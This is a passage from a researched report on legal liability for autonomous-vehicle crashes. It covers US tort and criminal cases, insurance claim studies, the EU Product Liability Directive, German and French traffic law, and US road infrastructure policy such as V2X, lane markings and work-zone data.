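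In March 2019 the prosecutor handling the case found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. Prosecutors said she had been watching a television show on her phone, while her lawyers said she was only listening to it and was checking work messages. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash.

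Vasquez had a clear duty to watch the road, so charging her was defensible. But Uber had designed the software, disabled the Volvo's automatic emergency braking and reduced the crew from two people to one. Prosecutors find it hard to charge a company over such decisions, because they usually need to show a criminal state of mind, and many employees may each have played a small part. Because Vasquez pleaded guilty, there was no trial to determine how much of the blame belonged to Uber.

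When a car has no safety driver, prosecutors may have nobody to charge for careless driving. They can still charge a company that conceals evidence, as they did with Cruise, but that charge does not punish the driving.

### Suing a driverless taxi company

Suppose a driverless taxi turns left across a cyclist's path and breaks her leg. She can sue the company for **negligence** if she can find a careless decision, such as releasing an update without enough testing, ignoring earlier near misses or leaving a dirty sensor in service. A remote assistant's bad advice could also make the company liable. Careless decisions are hard to find because thousands of engineering decisions may affect one turn, and the company holds the records.

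She could instead argue that the taxi drove worse than a careful person would have. Oscar Nilsson, a motorcyclist, tried this in 2018 after a collision with a Cruise test car in San Francisco. He sued General Motors for the car's negligent driving and did not allege a product defect. General Motors accepted that the car had to use reasonable care but disputed that it had failed to do so. The parties settled, so the court never decided whether this kind of claim can succeed.

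For a **design defect** claim, the cyclist doesn't have to show that anyone was careless in the ordinary sense. But under the risk-utility test she would probably need an expert to propose better software and explain why it would have prevented the crash. The company could reply that a more cautious turn would cause other crashes, for example by leaving the taxi stopped in the junction. Testing that reply could require the vehicle's logs, the source code and thousands of simulations. Few lawyers would take such a case over a broken leg, because the experts could cost more than the claim is worth.

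In federal court, the cyclist normally can't use a later repair, such as a software update, to prove a defect, although she may be able to use it if the company denies that the repair was feasible. This rule encourages companies to fix problems without fear of creating evidence against themselves. California, which has more than half of Waymo's fleet, allows such evidence in its state courts in strict product liability cases, so the choice of court could matter a great deal there.

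In some crashes, plaintiffs may not need such detailed proof. Many states let a jury infer a defect when a product fails in a way it ordinarily wouldn't. *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On* (Rabb, 2026) reports that a Florida appeals court upheld a $103 million award against Ford over a modified Mustang that exploded. A driverless taxi that hits a parked fire engine in clear weather might justify a similar inference. Inferring a defect from a badly judged left turn would be harder, because the software may have worked as designed.

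### Who counts as the driver in state law

State traffic laws can make the cyclist's claim easier. If a taxi runs a red light, the violation is often strong evidence of negligence, but only if the law identifies someone who had to obey the light. Florida and Texas treat an engaged ADS as the operator under their traffic codes. Michigan goes further for certain manufacturer-run fleets, requiring the manufacturer to assume liability when the ADS is at fault.

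Naming the software as the operator doesn't determine who pays. Software has no money or insurance, and a rule written for traffic tickets may not apply to a claim for damages. Michigan's approach is clearer for victims because it identifies a company, although they still have to show that the ADS was at fault.

### Insurance, settlements and arbitration

Required insurance also varies by state. Florida and Texas require driverless ride services to carry at least $1 million, while California requires $5 million. Any of these minimums would cover a broken leg, but they are all far below the $129 million that the *Benavides* jury thought two people's losses were worth. Alphabet could pay the rest from its own funds, but a small operator might go bankrupt.

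Most serious claims will probably be settled. Cruise reportedly paid at least $8 million to the woman its taxi dragged in San Francisco. Victims can receive money years earlier from a settlement than from a trial, but settlements are usually confidential and create no precedent. A company can also settle the cases it expects to lose and fight the ones it expects to win, so the published judgments may be misleading about how safe its vehicles are.

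Passengers may also be unable to take their claims to a jury, because ride-hailing terms often require private arbitration. In 2024 a New Jersey appeals court held that a couple injured in an Uber had to arbitrate because their daughter had accepted Uber's terms while ordering food on her mother's phone. Customers in Austin and Atlanta book Waymo's taxis through Uber, so similar disputes could arise there.

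An arbitration clause does not bind the cyclist, who never agreed to it, so the cyclist and a passenger who accepted the clause could have very different rights after the same crash. A passenger riding on a friend's booking may also have a good argument against arbitration. Arbitration can be cheaper and faster for a small claim, but confidential proceedings make it harder for other victims to learn about a recurring fault.

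### Making the manufacturer pay for every injury

Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin, two American law professors, proposed "manufacturer enterprise responsibility" in *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (2019). Manufacturers of highly automated vehicles would finance a fund that pays for injuries arising from the vehicles' operation. Injured people would not have to prove negligence or a defect, but they would lose their ordinary right to sue the manufacturer, and their compensation for pain and suffering would be limited.

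The proposal resembles workers' compensation, which pays for injuries at work without a dispute over fault. It would save a lot of money on lawyers and experts. It would also give manufacturers a reason to prevent any crash they could avoid cheaply, including crashes that no court would blame on a defect.

The limit on pain and suffering is the hardest part of the scheme to accept. By Tesla's account, the entire compensatory award in *Benavides* was for non-economic harm. That case would fall outside the scheme because Autopilot is a Level 2 system, but a similar family suing over a driverless car could receive far less. Manufacturers could also have to pay when a reckless human driver caused the crash, which would make automated vehicles more expensive even if they were safer.

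Abraham and Rabin would start the scheme only when highly automated vehicles make up a quarter of all registered vehicles. In the United States that is roughly 70 million vehicles, and Waymo has only a few thousand. Waiting avoids building a large fund for a few crashes, but until then, crash victims have to rely on existing law.

### A duty of care for the computer driver

William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman, a vehicle safety engineer, make a simpler proposal in *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023). They argue that a "computer driver" should owe other people the same duty of care as a human driver, and that the manufacturer should pay if the computer driver breaches it. The cyclist would have to show that a careful human would have avoided her, but she wouldn't need to find the faulty line of code.

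This would let courts use rules they already know, and ordinary lawyers could handle small claims. A human with a perfect record still has to pay after running a red light. That weakens an objection manufacturers may raise, that an ADS can be much safer than people overall and still make an occasional mistake no human would make. A better objection is that the human standard may be too low when a sensor can see something a person can't. Widen and Koopman's proposal would partly address this by keeping product liability claims available.

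*The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles* (2023) proposes that, at Level 3, a human driver should have at least ten seconds after a takeover request before any liability passes from the manufacturer. At 62 mph, a car covers about 900 feet in that time. The time drivers need will vary, but a fixed minimum would prevent a manufacturer from switching the system off just before a crash and blaming the driver.

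State legislatures could adopt this proposal without waiting for a federal standard or a large fleet, which makes it the most practical of the proposals. Manufacturers would still face some variation between states.

### Using federal performance standards

Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, would judge a vehicle's safety by the performance of the whole fleet instead of by an individual crash. In *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), he argues that a fully automated vehicle is reasonably safe if testing before sale shows it to be at least twice as safe as conventional vehicles. The manufacturer would also have to tell consumers about the remaining risk, using a figure such as the cost of insuring the vehicle. If NHTSA made these requirements federal standards, compliance would bar most state lawsuits over the vehicle's driving. Manufacturers would still be liable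 for failures such as hacking or broken equipment.

This reflects the fact that one program drives a whole fleet of driverless cars. A change that prevents one crash might cause ten others, and a jury looking at a single injured cyclist may not notice. Geistfeld's approach would also protect companies from 50 different state standards.

The cyclist would benefit less. If the fleet met the federal standard, she might recover nothing from the manufacturer for a mistake that would make a human driver liable. She would then have to rely on other insurance or on a claim that something had malfunctioned.

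A company would need about 480 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its driving system causes deaths at half the current American rate. Less serious crashes provide evidence much sooner, but they may not predict deaths accurately.

NHTSA has no such standard, and its planned competence tests would measure specific driving skills rather than the safety of a whole fleet. Even a new federal standard would not automatically block lawsuits. Under federal law, complying with a standard does not remove liability under state common law. However, the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that a lawsuit can't go ahead if it conflicts with the purpose of a federal standard. To block such lawsuits, NHTSA would therefore have to explain clearly why state claims would undermine its rule.

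### What insurance claims show

These proposals would be easier to finance if driverless cars caused few injuries. Insurance claims are useful evidence because they record requests for compensation, while police reports miss many minor crashes. Luigi Di Lillo of the reinsurer Swiss Re and colleagues compared claims against Waymo with claims against human drivers in *Comparative Safety Performance of Autonomous- and Human Drivers* (2023) and *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (2024).

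| | 2023 study | 2024 study |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 3.8 million | 25.3 million |
| Human comparison | Over 600,000 claims and 125 billion miles | Over 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles |
| Property damage claims | 76% fewer | 88% fewer |
| Bodily injury claims | None, with about 4 expected | 2, with about 26 expected |

The 2024 study also compared Waymo with recent car models, many of which have modern safety features. Waymo still had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims, so its advantage doesn't come only from using newer cars.

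Because Waymo had only two injury claims, chance could have affected the result. But even at the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, about seven claims over the same distance, Waymo's rate would be more than 70% below the human rate. The human figures came from the areas where Waymo operated, which makes the comparison fairer, though they couldn't match every street and time of day.

Waymo supplied the driverless data for both studies, and employees of Waymo and Swiss Re wrote them. An independent analysis would therefore be useful, although Swiss Re has a commercial interest in estimating risk correctly. A bigger limitation is that liability claims exclude many crashes in which another driver was at fault. They measure how often people seek compensation from Waymo rather than how often people get hurt around its cars.

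The 2024 results also cover an earlier, smaller service. Waymo has since expanded to new cities and had problems with school buses and construction zones, so its current claims rate could differ. The results do not apply to Tesla or Zoox, whose vehicles use different sensors and software.

Insurers' costs may not fall as much as the number of claims. Even with 92% fewer injury claims, insurers would pay as much in total as before if the average claim cost about 12 times as much. Awards like the one in *Benavides* make such an increase possible, especially if juries are more willing to punish a large company than a distracted driver.

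## Liability in the European Union: the new Product Liability Directive and national traffic law

A cyclist hit by a driverless taxi in the United States may have to prove that its software was defective before anyone pays her. In Germany or France, she can claim from the taxi's motor insurer without proving fault or a defect. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The EU's new Product Liability Directive should make that recovery easier, but it covers only products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, so no court had applied it by early December.

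### Germany: the keeper pays

A 2026 Bundestag research paper divides German traffic liability into the keeper's strict liability, the driver's liability for fault, and compulsory insurance.

The keeper must pay for any injury or property damage the vehicle causes while in operation, even if nobody was at fault. The main exception is force majeure, an extraordinary event from outside road traffic, which courts rarely accept. A software failure doesn't qualify because it comes from the vehicle itself. A cyberattack comes from outside, but Schwartz (2021) argues that it probably wouldn't qualify either, because attacks are becoming too common to count as extraordinary.

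The driver is also liable unless he proves that he was not at fault. German law still treats the person who switches on a Level 3 system as the driver, but someone who was lawfully looking away when the system failed has a good chance of proving that he was not at fault. A driverless taxi has no driver, and a victim suing the technical supervisor would have to prove that the supervisor made a mistake.

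Every keeper must have liability insurance, and the victim can claim directly from the insurer. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, the bill behind the 2021 Act on autonomous driving, changed both traffic law and the insurance rules, so a keeper must now insure the technical supervisor too.

German law caps strict liability and doubles the caps when an automated system was driving. The cap rises from €5 million to €10 million for all the people killed or injured in one accident, and from €1 million to €2 million for property damage. The higher caps make up for the missing driver, since a victim can claim unlimited damages from a careless driver. They are still low for a crash that leaves several young people needing lifelong care. Those victims would have to prove fault or a product defect to recover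 damages above the cap.

The 2021 Act also extended strict liability to autonomous vehicles that can't exceed 20 km/h, such as slow shuttles, while they are driving themselves. Other vehicles this slow, such as some farm machinery, are normally exempt.

One gap remains at Level 3. Strict liability doesn't protect a person who was operating the vehicle, so someone in the driving seat who is hurt when the system fails has no strict liability claim against the keeper. In Britain, that person can claim from the insurer.

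### France: protection for everyone except drivers

France's 1985 Badinter law applies whenever a motor vehicle is "involved" in an accident. The victim claims from the driver or the vehicle's custodian, and in practice from their insurer. Force majeure is no defence, so a cyberattack wouldn't defeat a French claim, even if a German court accepted the attack as extraordinary.

The law gives pedestrians, cyclists and passengers extra protection. Their own carelessness doesn't reduce their compensation for injuries unless it was inexcusable and the only cause of the accident. French courts define inexcusable fault very narrowly, and running a red light on a bicycle doesn't normally qualify. For victims under 16, over 70 or with a disability of at least 80%, even inexcusable fault doesn't reduce compensation unless they deliberately sought the harm. In Germany, by contrast, an adult cyclist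 who was half to blame can lose half of her compensation.

The 1985 law makes a vehicle's custodian liable as well as its driver, so it also works for a vehicle with nobody at the wheel. The custodian is whoever has the use, direction and control of the vehicle, which would normally be the taxi operator. An operator could argue that the company writing the software has the real control. But compulsory insurance covers anyone with custody of the vehicle, so the victim shouldn't have to wait for a court to decide who the custodian is. The insurer must normally offer an injured person compensation within eight months of the accident.

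Drivers have weaker protection, because their own fault can reduce or remove their compensation. This will probably cause disputes over Level 3 cars, since it is unclear whether someone who was reading while the system drove should count as a driver for this purpose.

The ordinance of April 2021 covers criminal responsibility and doesn't change these compensation rules. While an ADS is driving within its conditions of use, the driver isn't criminally responsible for offences caused by its driving. The driver becomes responsible again after taking over, or after failing to do so by the end of the transition period. Drivers must also respond to police instructions and make way for emergency vehicles.

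If the system kills or injures someone while it is driving, prosecutors can charge the manufacturer with involuntary homicide or injury, but they must prove that the manufacturer was at fault. They can charge the company itself, whereas German criminal law applies only to individuals, so a German company can face only an administrative fine.

### What EU motor insurance law covers

The EU's Motor Insurance Directive of 2009, amended in 2021, requires member states to ensure that vehicles have liability insurance valid throughout the EU. The insurance must cover at least €6.45 million per accident or €1.3 million per victim for injuries, and at least €1.3 million per accident for property damage. Victims can claim directly from the insurer, and each state must have a body that compensates people hit by uninsured or unidentified vehicles.

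The Motor Insurance Directive leaves liability to national law, so an insurer has to pay only if that law gives the victim a claim. In Ireland, an injured cyclist generally has to prove negligence. Irish victims of a driverless taxi could therefore face much the same problem as American ones, even though they have an insurer to claim from.

### Software as a product

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the European Union's 1985 product liability directive. Both make the manufacturer strictly liable. In the original text, the new directive applied to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and the old one to those placed on the market before that date, so neither covered products placed on the market that day. A correction in May 2026 closed this gap.

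The new directive counts software as a product, whether it runs in the car or in the cloud, and treats its developer as a manufacturer. Lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product under the old directive. If one company builds a taxi and another supplies defective driving software, a cyclist injured as a result can claim full compensation from either. Online services that a product needs to work, such as live traffic data, count as components if the manufacturer controls them. An internet connection does not count as a component, but a taxi that becomes dangerous when it loses its connection can be defective.

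The directive also covers companies that never sell a vehicle. It applies to products first put into service in a business, and a company that makes a product for its own use counts as a manufacturer. Waymo could therefore be liable for a taxi in Munich even if it had never sold the car. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative instead. This could matter in Zagreb, where Verne works with the Chinese company Pony.ai.

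Compensation covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of private data. National law decides whether victims can also claim for pain and suffering. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, notes that the new directive removes the €500 deduction for property damage. It also removes the option for states to cap a manufacturer's total liability for identical products with the same defect. Germany had set its cap at €85 million. Such a cap could have mattered for automated vehicles, because one faulty software update can reach a whole fleet overnight.

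### What counts as a defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. According to the directive's preamble, warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and manufacturers must allow for foreseeable misuse, including a lapse of concentration. These rules would help the victims of a driver-assistance crash like the one in *Benavides*. The victims would also get more of their compensation from the manufacturer, because under the directive a third party's fault, such as the driver's, doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes them.

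Under the old rules, a manufacturer could avoid liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. That defence suited products that don't change after sale, but a car can receive new driving software every few weeks. The new directive removes the defence for defects caused by software, updates or online services that the manufacturer still controls. A manufacturer has control if it can send updates, even if it sold the car years ago.

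The directive also covers a failure to provide updates needed for safety, but it doesn't create a separate duty to issue them. The manufacturer isn't liable if the owner fails to install an update. Releasing an improved version doesn't by itself prove that the previous one was defective.

Some systems continue to learn after they go on sale. The manufacturer can't avoid liability by arguing that it never programmed the dangerous behaviour, because it chose to build a system that could develop it.

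Vehicles already in service remain under the old rules unless they are substantially modified, in which case the directive treats them as new products. An update can be a substantial modification if it changes the vehicle's purpose or performance in an unforeseen way and increases the danger. A taxi that entered service in Zagreb in April 2026 might therefore come under the new rules after a major update. Minor updates will be harder to classify, so courts may have to deal with both directives for years.

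### Disclosure and presumptions

The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. The directive makes this easier in two ways.

First, if the claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form, which will be useful for sensor logs.

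This is a large change in countries where parties rarely have to hand over documents that help their opponents. DIHK's *Stellungnahme Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), from the German chambers of commerce, objects that the rules contradict basic principles of German civil procedure. It warns that companies will have to prepare elaborate documentation to protect themselves against speculative requests for evidence. The plausibility test should stop the most speculative of these, but the concern about trade secrets is reasonable because driving software is often a company's most valuable asset.

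Second, the court must presume certain facts unless the manufacturer disproves them:

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer failed to disclose relevant evidence | A defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect |
| An obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage | A defect |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The causal link |
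| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The last presumption matters most for automated driving. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of technical complexity, and claimants can show that proof is too difficult without explaining how the system works. But judges will decide what "excessively difficult" and "likely" mean, and CMS's *New evidence law in product liability* (2025), from the law firm's French office, notes that the reform's scope depends on how they apply it.

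Courts must also presume that a vehicle is defective if EU or national law requires it to log its operation and it can't. Manufacturers therefore can't benefit from leaving out the data recorder that would show what went wrong.

### The remaining defences

A manufacturer can still escape liability by proving that legal requirements caused the defect. Type approval alone is not enough, because an approved vehicle can still be unsafe in situations the authority never tested.

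The "development risk" defence is likely to cause more argument. It protects a manufacturer from liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time. A robotaxi company might claim that no existing test could have revealed a rare software error. However, the relevant period includes the time when the manufacturer still controls the product. Once similar near misses appear in the fleet's data, the company will find it hard to argue that nobody could have discovered the problem.

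Member states can remove this defence. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of national legislation, reports that Finland excludes it while Germany keeps it for most products. Finland and Sweden also proposed a lower threshold for the presumption that applies when a claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving a case. The directive doesn't expressly allow this, so the EU's Court of Justice may have to decide whether it is permitted.

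### Which countries are ready

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. With less than four months left, Reed Smith found that only three of the 27 had done so. Germany has since joined them. *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026) gave 8 October as the date of the Bundestag's vote, and *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that the Bundestag passed the law that month.

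| Country | Latest known position |
|---|---|
| Hungary | Adopted on 16 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | Adopted on 25 June 2026 |
| Croatia | Adopted by 7 July 2026 |
| Germany | Passed by the Bundestag in October 2026, to apply from 9 December |
| Austria | No government bill before parliament on 4 December 2026 |
| France | No published draft in August 2026 |
| Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain | No known public progress in August 2026 |

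Croatia's early adoption of the directive is useful because the country has Europe's first driverless taxis. Austria will probably miss the deadline, since Januschewsky found that its government had still not sent its bill to parliament five days beforehand.

If a member state is late in writing the directive into national law, a victim there normally can't rely on it directly against a private company. Judges must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they can't invent a presumption that contradicts that law. The victim might be able to claim compensation from the state for its delay, which would mean a second lawsuit.

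### A taxi, a cyclist and a faulty update

Suppose a driverless taxi that entered service in 2027 receives an update that makes it worse at recognising bicycles. A week later, it is travelling through a town at 50 km/h when a cyclist ignores a give-way sign and crosses in plain view at 15 km/h. The taxi doesn't brake, and the cyclist's injuries cost her €600,000. One company operates the taxi, and another made both the vehicle and its software. Assume that both countries have put the directive into national law and that a court considers the cyclist half to blame.

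| | Germany | France |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays first | The operator's motor insurer | The operator's motor insurer |
| Effect of the cyclist's mistake | Halves her compensation | None, unless inexcusable and the only cause |
| What the insurer pays | €300,000 | €600,000 |
| What it might recover from the manufacturer | Up to €300,000 | €300,000 if the court reduces the claim for her mistake |

Her health insurer might pay the hospital first and reclaim the cost, but that wouldn't change the totals. She could also sue the manufacturer directly, but she has little reason to because the motor insurer owes her the money.

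The directive allows claims by someone who has taken over an injured person's rights, such as an insurer that has compensated her. National law determines how the operator and manufacturer share the cost. If the operator knew about the fault and kept the taxi running, its insurer may have to bear part of the cost. In France, the insurer could have to bear €300,000 even if the manufacturer caused the crash, because product liability law allows compensation to be reduced for the cyclist's mistake and the 1985 traffic law doesn't.

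The insurer now has to show that the taxi was defective. The EU's 2022 technical regulation requires a fully automated vehicle to avoid a cyclist in these conditions, so the taxi's failure would be strong evidence that it broke a mandatory safety rule. If the court agreed, it would presume a defect. It would probably presume the causal link as well, since hitting cyclists is the typical result of failing to recognise them.

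If a parked van had hidden the cyclist, the case would be harder, because the regulation requires the taxi only to reduce its speed. The insurer would ask for the taxi's logs and for test results from before and after the update. If a court ordered the manufacturer to disclose them and it refused, the court would presume a defect. If the manufacturer handed over the results of a million simulations that no outside expert could readily interpret, the insurer could argue that proving a defect was excessively difficult. The insurer would still need to show that a defect was likely, for example with data indicating that near misses with cyclists had doubled since the update.

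The manufacturer could respond by replaying the crash in simulation with the old software. If the old version also hit the cyclist, the update probably made no difference. That wouldn't necessarily clear the manufacturer, because both versions might be defective. But if the simulation showed that the cyclist appeared too late for any vehicle to stop, the claim could fail.

### Why the Commission withdrew the AI Liability Directive

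In September 2022 the Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive alongside what became the new Product Liability Directive. The AI Liability Directive dealt with claims based on fault, such as those against a company that used an AI system carelessly. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, courts would also have presumed that a company's proven fault had caused the system's harmful output.

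The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew it later that year. Critics in industry and some governments thought the proposal overlapped with the Product Liability Directive and the EU's AI Act. The Commission was also trying to reduce regulation on business. Axel Voss, who led the European Parliament's work on the proposal, opposed the withdrawal and warned that it would leave legal uncertainty.

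The decision makes little difference to the cyclist in Germany or France, who doesn't have to prove fault. It matters more in a country like Ireland, where she would have to show that the taxi operator was negligent. The Product Liability Directive helps her claim against the manufacturer but not against a separate operator that ignored warnings or trained its remote staff poorly.

### Should keepers bear the cost?

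Keeper liability gets victims paid quickly, but it initially places the cost on someone who may have had no influence over the crash. As in Britain, if insurers can't recover the money from manufacturers, owners pay for bad software through their premiums and manufacturers have less reason to improve it.

Recovery is likely to be incomplete even under the new directive, since small claims rarely justify the cost of software experts. The directive also excludes damage to property used only for professional purposes, so an insurer that has paid for a wrecked delivery van would need another legal basis for its claim, which may require proof of fault.

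Defenders of keeper liability can reply that victims would otherwise have to fight the manufacturer themselves, whereas an insurer can combine evidence from many crashes. Premiums can also put some pressure on manufacturers. German insurers already group car models by their claims record, so a model with poor software should cost more to insure and become harder to sell. This pressure is weaker when a model is new and has few claims, or when an update makes a safe model dangerous.

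In 2020 the European Parliament proposed making the operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable, including "backend" operators that control the technology from a distance. A company that continuously managed a car's driving software could have had to pay for a crash even without proof of a defect. The Commission didn't adopt this. The proposal would have put more of the cost of crashes on the companies that control the software, but they would also have had to pay for some crashes that no software could have prevented.

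The dispute matters less for many robotaxis because the manufacturer, software developer and operator may belong to the same group. If Waymo is both the keeper and the developer, it pays for bad software through its insurance premiums or directly. The problem is more serious for private cars and for small operators that buy vehicles from a large manufacturer. A bus company with five shuttles may have little power to negotiate a contract that makes the manufacturer cover its losses.

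Better access to vehicle data would help without changing who pays the victim. German insurers have long wanted an independent trustee to hold the data, so that a manufacturer doesn't control the evidence about its own product. The new disclosure rules apply only once a case is in court. If insurers could see the relevant logs soon after a crash, they and manufacturers could settle many claims too small to justify a lawsuit.

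## Roads in the United States: vehicles that must cope with existing infrastructure

States, counties and cities own most roads in the United States, and the federal government does not expect them to rebuild these roads for automated vehicles. Under the national strategy of September 2026, the vehicles must operate safely on existing roads. Fischer notes that the strategy rules out making deployment conditional on "smart" roads or V2X (radio communication between vehicles and their surroundings).

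This view predates the Trump administration's strategy. Participants in the *Automated Vehicle Standing Advisory Committee Cross Industry Report* (2021), from the transport technology association ITS America, generally saw no need for road programmes for automated vehicles, because developers were already designing for ordinary roads. They wanted authorities to keep roads in good repair and improve the national rules on signs and markings, which would also help human drivers. They did support spending on broadband and other digital infrastructure. ITS America's *Technology Blueprint* (2025) also calls for investment in V2X and digital infrastructure to reduce road deaths.

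There is a good practical argument for the federal position. If robotaxis needed a transmitter at every junction, they could run only where a city had bought the transmitters, whereas Waymo has expanded across the country without them. A vehicle that relied on transmitters would also need to drive safely when one failed, so its developer would still have to solve the harder problem of driving without them.

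### The 2024 plan for connected roads

Two years earlier, the U.S. Department of Transportation had much bigger plans for roads. Its *Saving Lives with Connectivity* (2024), published under President Biden, set out a path to nationwide vehicle-to-everything (V2X) communication by 2036. The plan covers two kinds. With direct V2X, vehicles constantly broadcast their position and speed over a short distance, so a car can detect another one hidden around a corner. Network V2X uses mobile phone networks and suits less urgent information, such as a closure ten miles ahead.

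| Target | By 2028 | By 2031 | By 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Highway System with V2X | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| Junctions with traffic lights that have V2X, in the 75 largest metropolitan areas | 25% | 50% | 85% |
| All junctions nationwide | No target | 40% | 75% |
| Vehicles able to use the reserved radio band | 2 carmakers producing or committed | 5 models | 20 models |

The department based its case partly on a 2017 NHTSA estimate that two warning systems, one for crossing traffic at junctions and one for left turns, could prevent between 439,000 and 615,000 crashes and save between 987 and 1,366 lives a year. But these figures assume full implementation, and direct communication between vehicles works only if both have a radio. If a fifth of cars have one, both cars can communicate in only about 4% of encounters between two cars. The first buyers therefore pay for a safety feature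 that hardly ever works, which helps explain why carmakers have been slow to install it.

Changes in radio policy made the problem worse. In 1999 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) reserved 75 megahertz of radio spectrum for transport. States and carmakers tested a technology similar to Wi-Fi in this band, but few production cars used it. In 2020 the FCC gave 45 megahertz to Wi-Fi and kept the top 30, from 5.895 to 5.925 gigahertz, for transport. It also chose a newer technology that is based on mobile phone standards and cannot communicate directly with the older radios.

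In November 2023 the Transportation Department withdrew its proposal to require the older radios in all new cars. By April 2024 the FCC had granted 50 waivers to states and other organisations to start using the newer technology early. It adopted final rules in November 2024 and gave users of the older radios about two years to stop. A state that had equipped its junctions early could therefore end up with obsolete hardware, which is probably the best argument against asking road authorities to invest ahead of demand.

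The 2024 plan created no mandate and had no dedicated funding, so the department could change direction without repealing anything. The reserved band and its rules remain. About $200 million of grant-funded projects were under way in 2024, but many of the grants came from the transport funding law that Congress has yet to replace. The 2036 targets now look unrealistic because they depend on states and carmakers spending their own money on something the department no longer treats as necessary for automation. V2X could still be worthwhile for human drivers, who also can't see around corners, even if the strategy is right that automated vehicles don't need it.

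### Lane markings

Many of the systems on the road today depend more on painted lane markings than on radio communication, because most driver assistance systems find the lane with a camera. Waymo's cars also use laser sensors and detailed maps, so they can often work out where a lane runs after its markings have worn away.

A camera detects a line by the difference in brightness between the paint and the road surface. A white line stands out on fresh black asphalt but can almost disappear on pale concrete in sunlight. At night the line has to reflect the headlights back towards the car, and it reflects less light as traffic and snowploughs wear away its surface. A wider line covers more of the camera's image, which leaves more to detect when part of the paint is missing.

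For *Prioritizing Roadway Pavement Marking Maintenance Using Lane Keep Assist Sensor Data* (2021), Mahlberg, Sakhare, Li and colleagues drove more than 5,000 miles of interstate in Indiana and recorded where a car's lane-keeping system could detect the markings. The system detected the lines on both sides of the lane 80.2% of the time in 2020 and 92.3% in 2021. The study shows that a state can use ordinary cars to find the stretches that need repainting, which is much cheaper than sending out inspectors. The comparison between years does not isolate the effects of line width, contrast or wear, so it can't show how much a wider line would help.

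The Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices, the national standard for signs, signals and markings, has included a part on automated vehicles since its 2023 edition. It advises authorities to consider:

- lines at least six inches wide on freeways and their ramps, instead of the traditional four
- contrast markings, usually black paint next to the white, on pale surfaces
- continuous lines where roadworks begin and where lanes shift

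None of this is compulsory, and a six-inch line needs 50 percent more paint than a four-inch one. A separate federal rule from 2022 addresses wear by giving authorities until September 2026 to adopt a method for keeping markings reflective on busier roads with speed limits of 35 mph or more. The rule was written for people driving at night, but it also helps cameras.

Seven states discuss related problems in the Automated Vehicle Pooled Fund Study's *Infrastructure Owner Operators Strategic Roadmap for Accelerated Adoption of Automated Vehicles*. One is "ghost" lines, the traces of old markings left after a crew moves a lane for roadworks. Another is LED signs that flicker too fast for people to notice, so a camera with a short exposure can photograph a sign while part of it is dark. Both can confuse a vehicle on a road that looks clear to a human driver. The 2026 strategy includes further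 revisions to the manual, so the federal government still influences what roads look like even though it isn't asking for new investment.

### Telling vehicles about roadworks

Roadworks are harder for an automated vehicle to handle than worn lane markings because they make its map wrong. A lane that was open in the morning may contain workers and machinery by the evening. The Federal Highway Administration, which sets national road standards, started the Work Zone Data Initiative so that authorities could describe roadworks in a common digital format.

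Road authorities use the resulting format, the Work Zone Data Exchange, to publish an online file that they keep up to date. The file lists each work zone's road and direction, start and end points, dates and affected lanes. It can also show whether workers are present and whether the times are confirmed or only planned. A robotaxi company can download the file every few minutes and route its cars around the work zones.

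The difference between planned and confirmed times matters. If a crew gets permission to close a lane from 9 p.m. but starts at 8:20, a feed based on the permit will be wrong for 40 minutes. Connected equipment, such as an arrow board that reports its position when a worker switches it on, can reduce this problem. But somebody has to buy the equipment, and an emergency repair may start before anyone has updated the feed.

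The strategy's Interstate Corridor Modernization initiative aims to share this kind of information across state lines in real time. *What DOT's Automated Vehicle Strategy Means for Trucking* (Lockridge, 2026) lists emergency closures, work zones and temporary lane shifts among its possible uses. Common formats are especially useful for lorries that cross state lines, since their software should be able to process a closure in New Mexico the same way as one in Texas. Federal officials are also working on machine-readable traffic rules. Both projects are modest compared with the 2024 plan, because they mainly require authorities to publish information they already have.

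### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's freeway problems in 2026 are the clearest test of the federal position. In June the company recalled almost 4,000 vehicles after several had driven into closed construction zones in San Francisco and Phoenix, according to ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). Some had driven past ramp closure signs (CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*).

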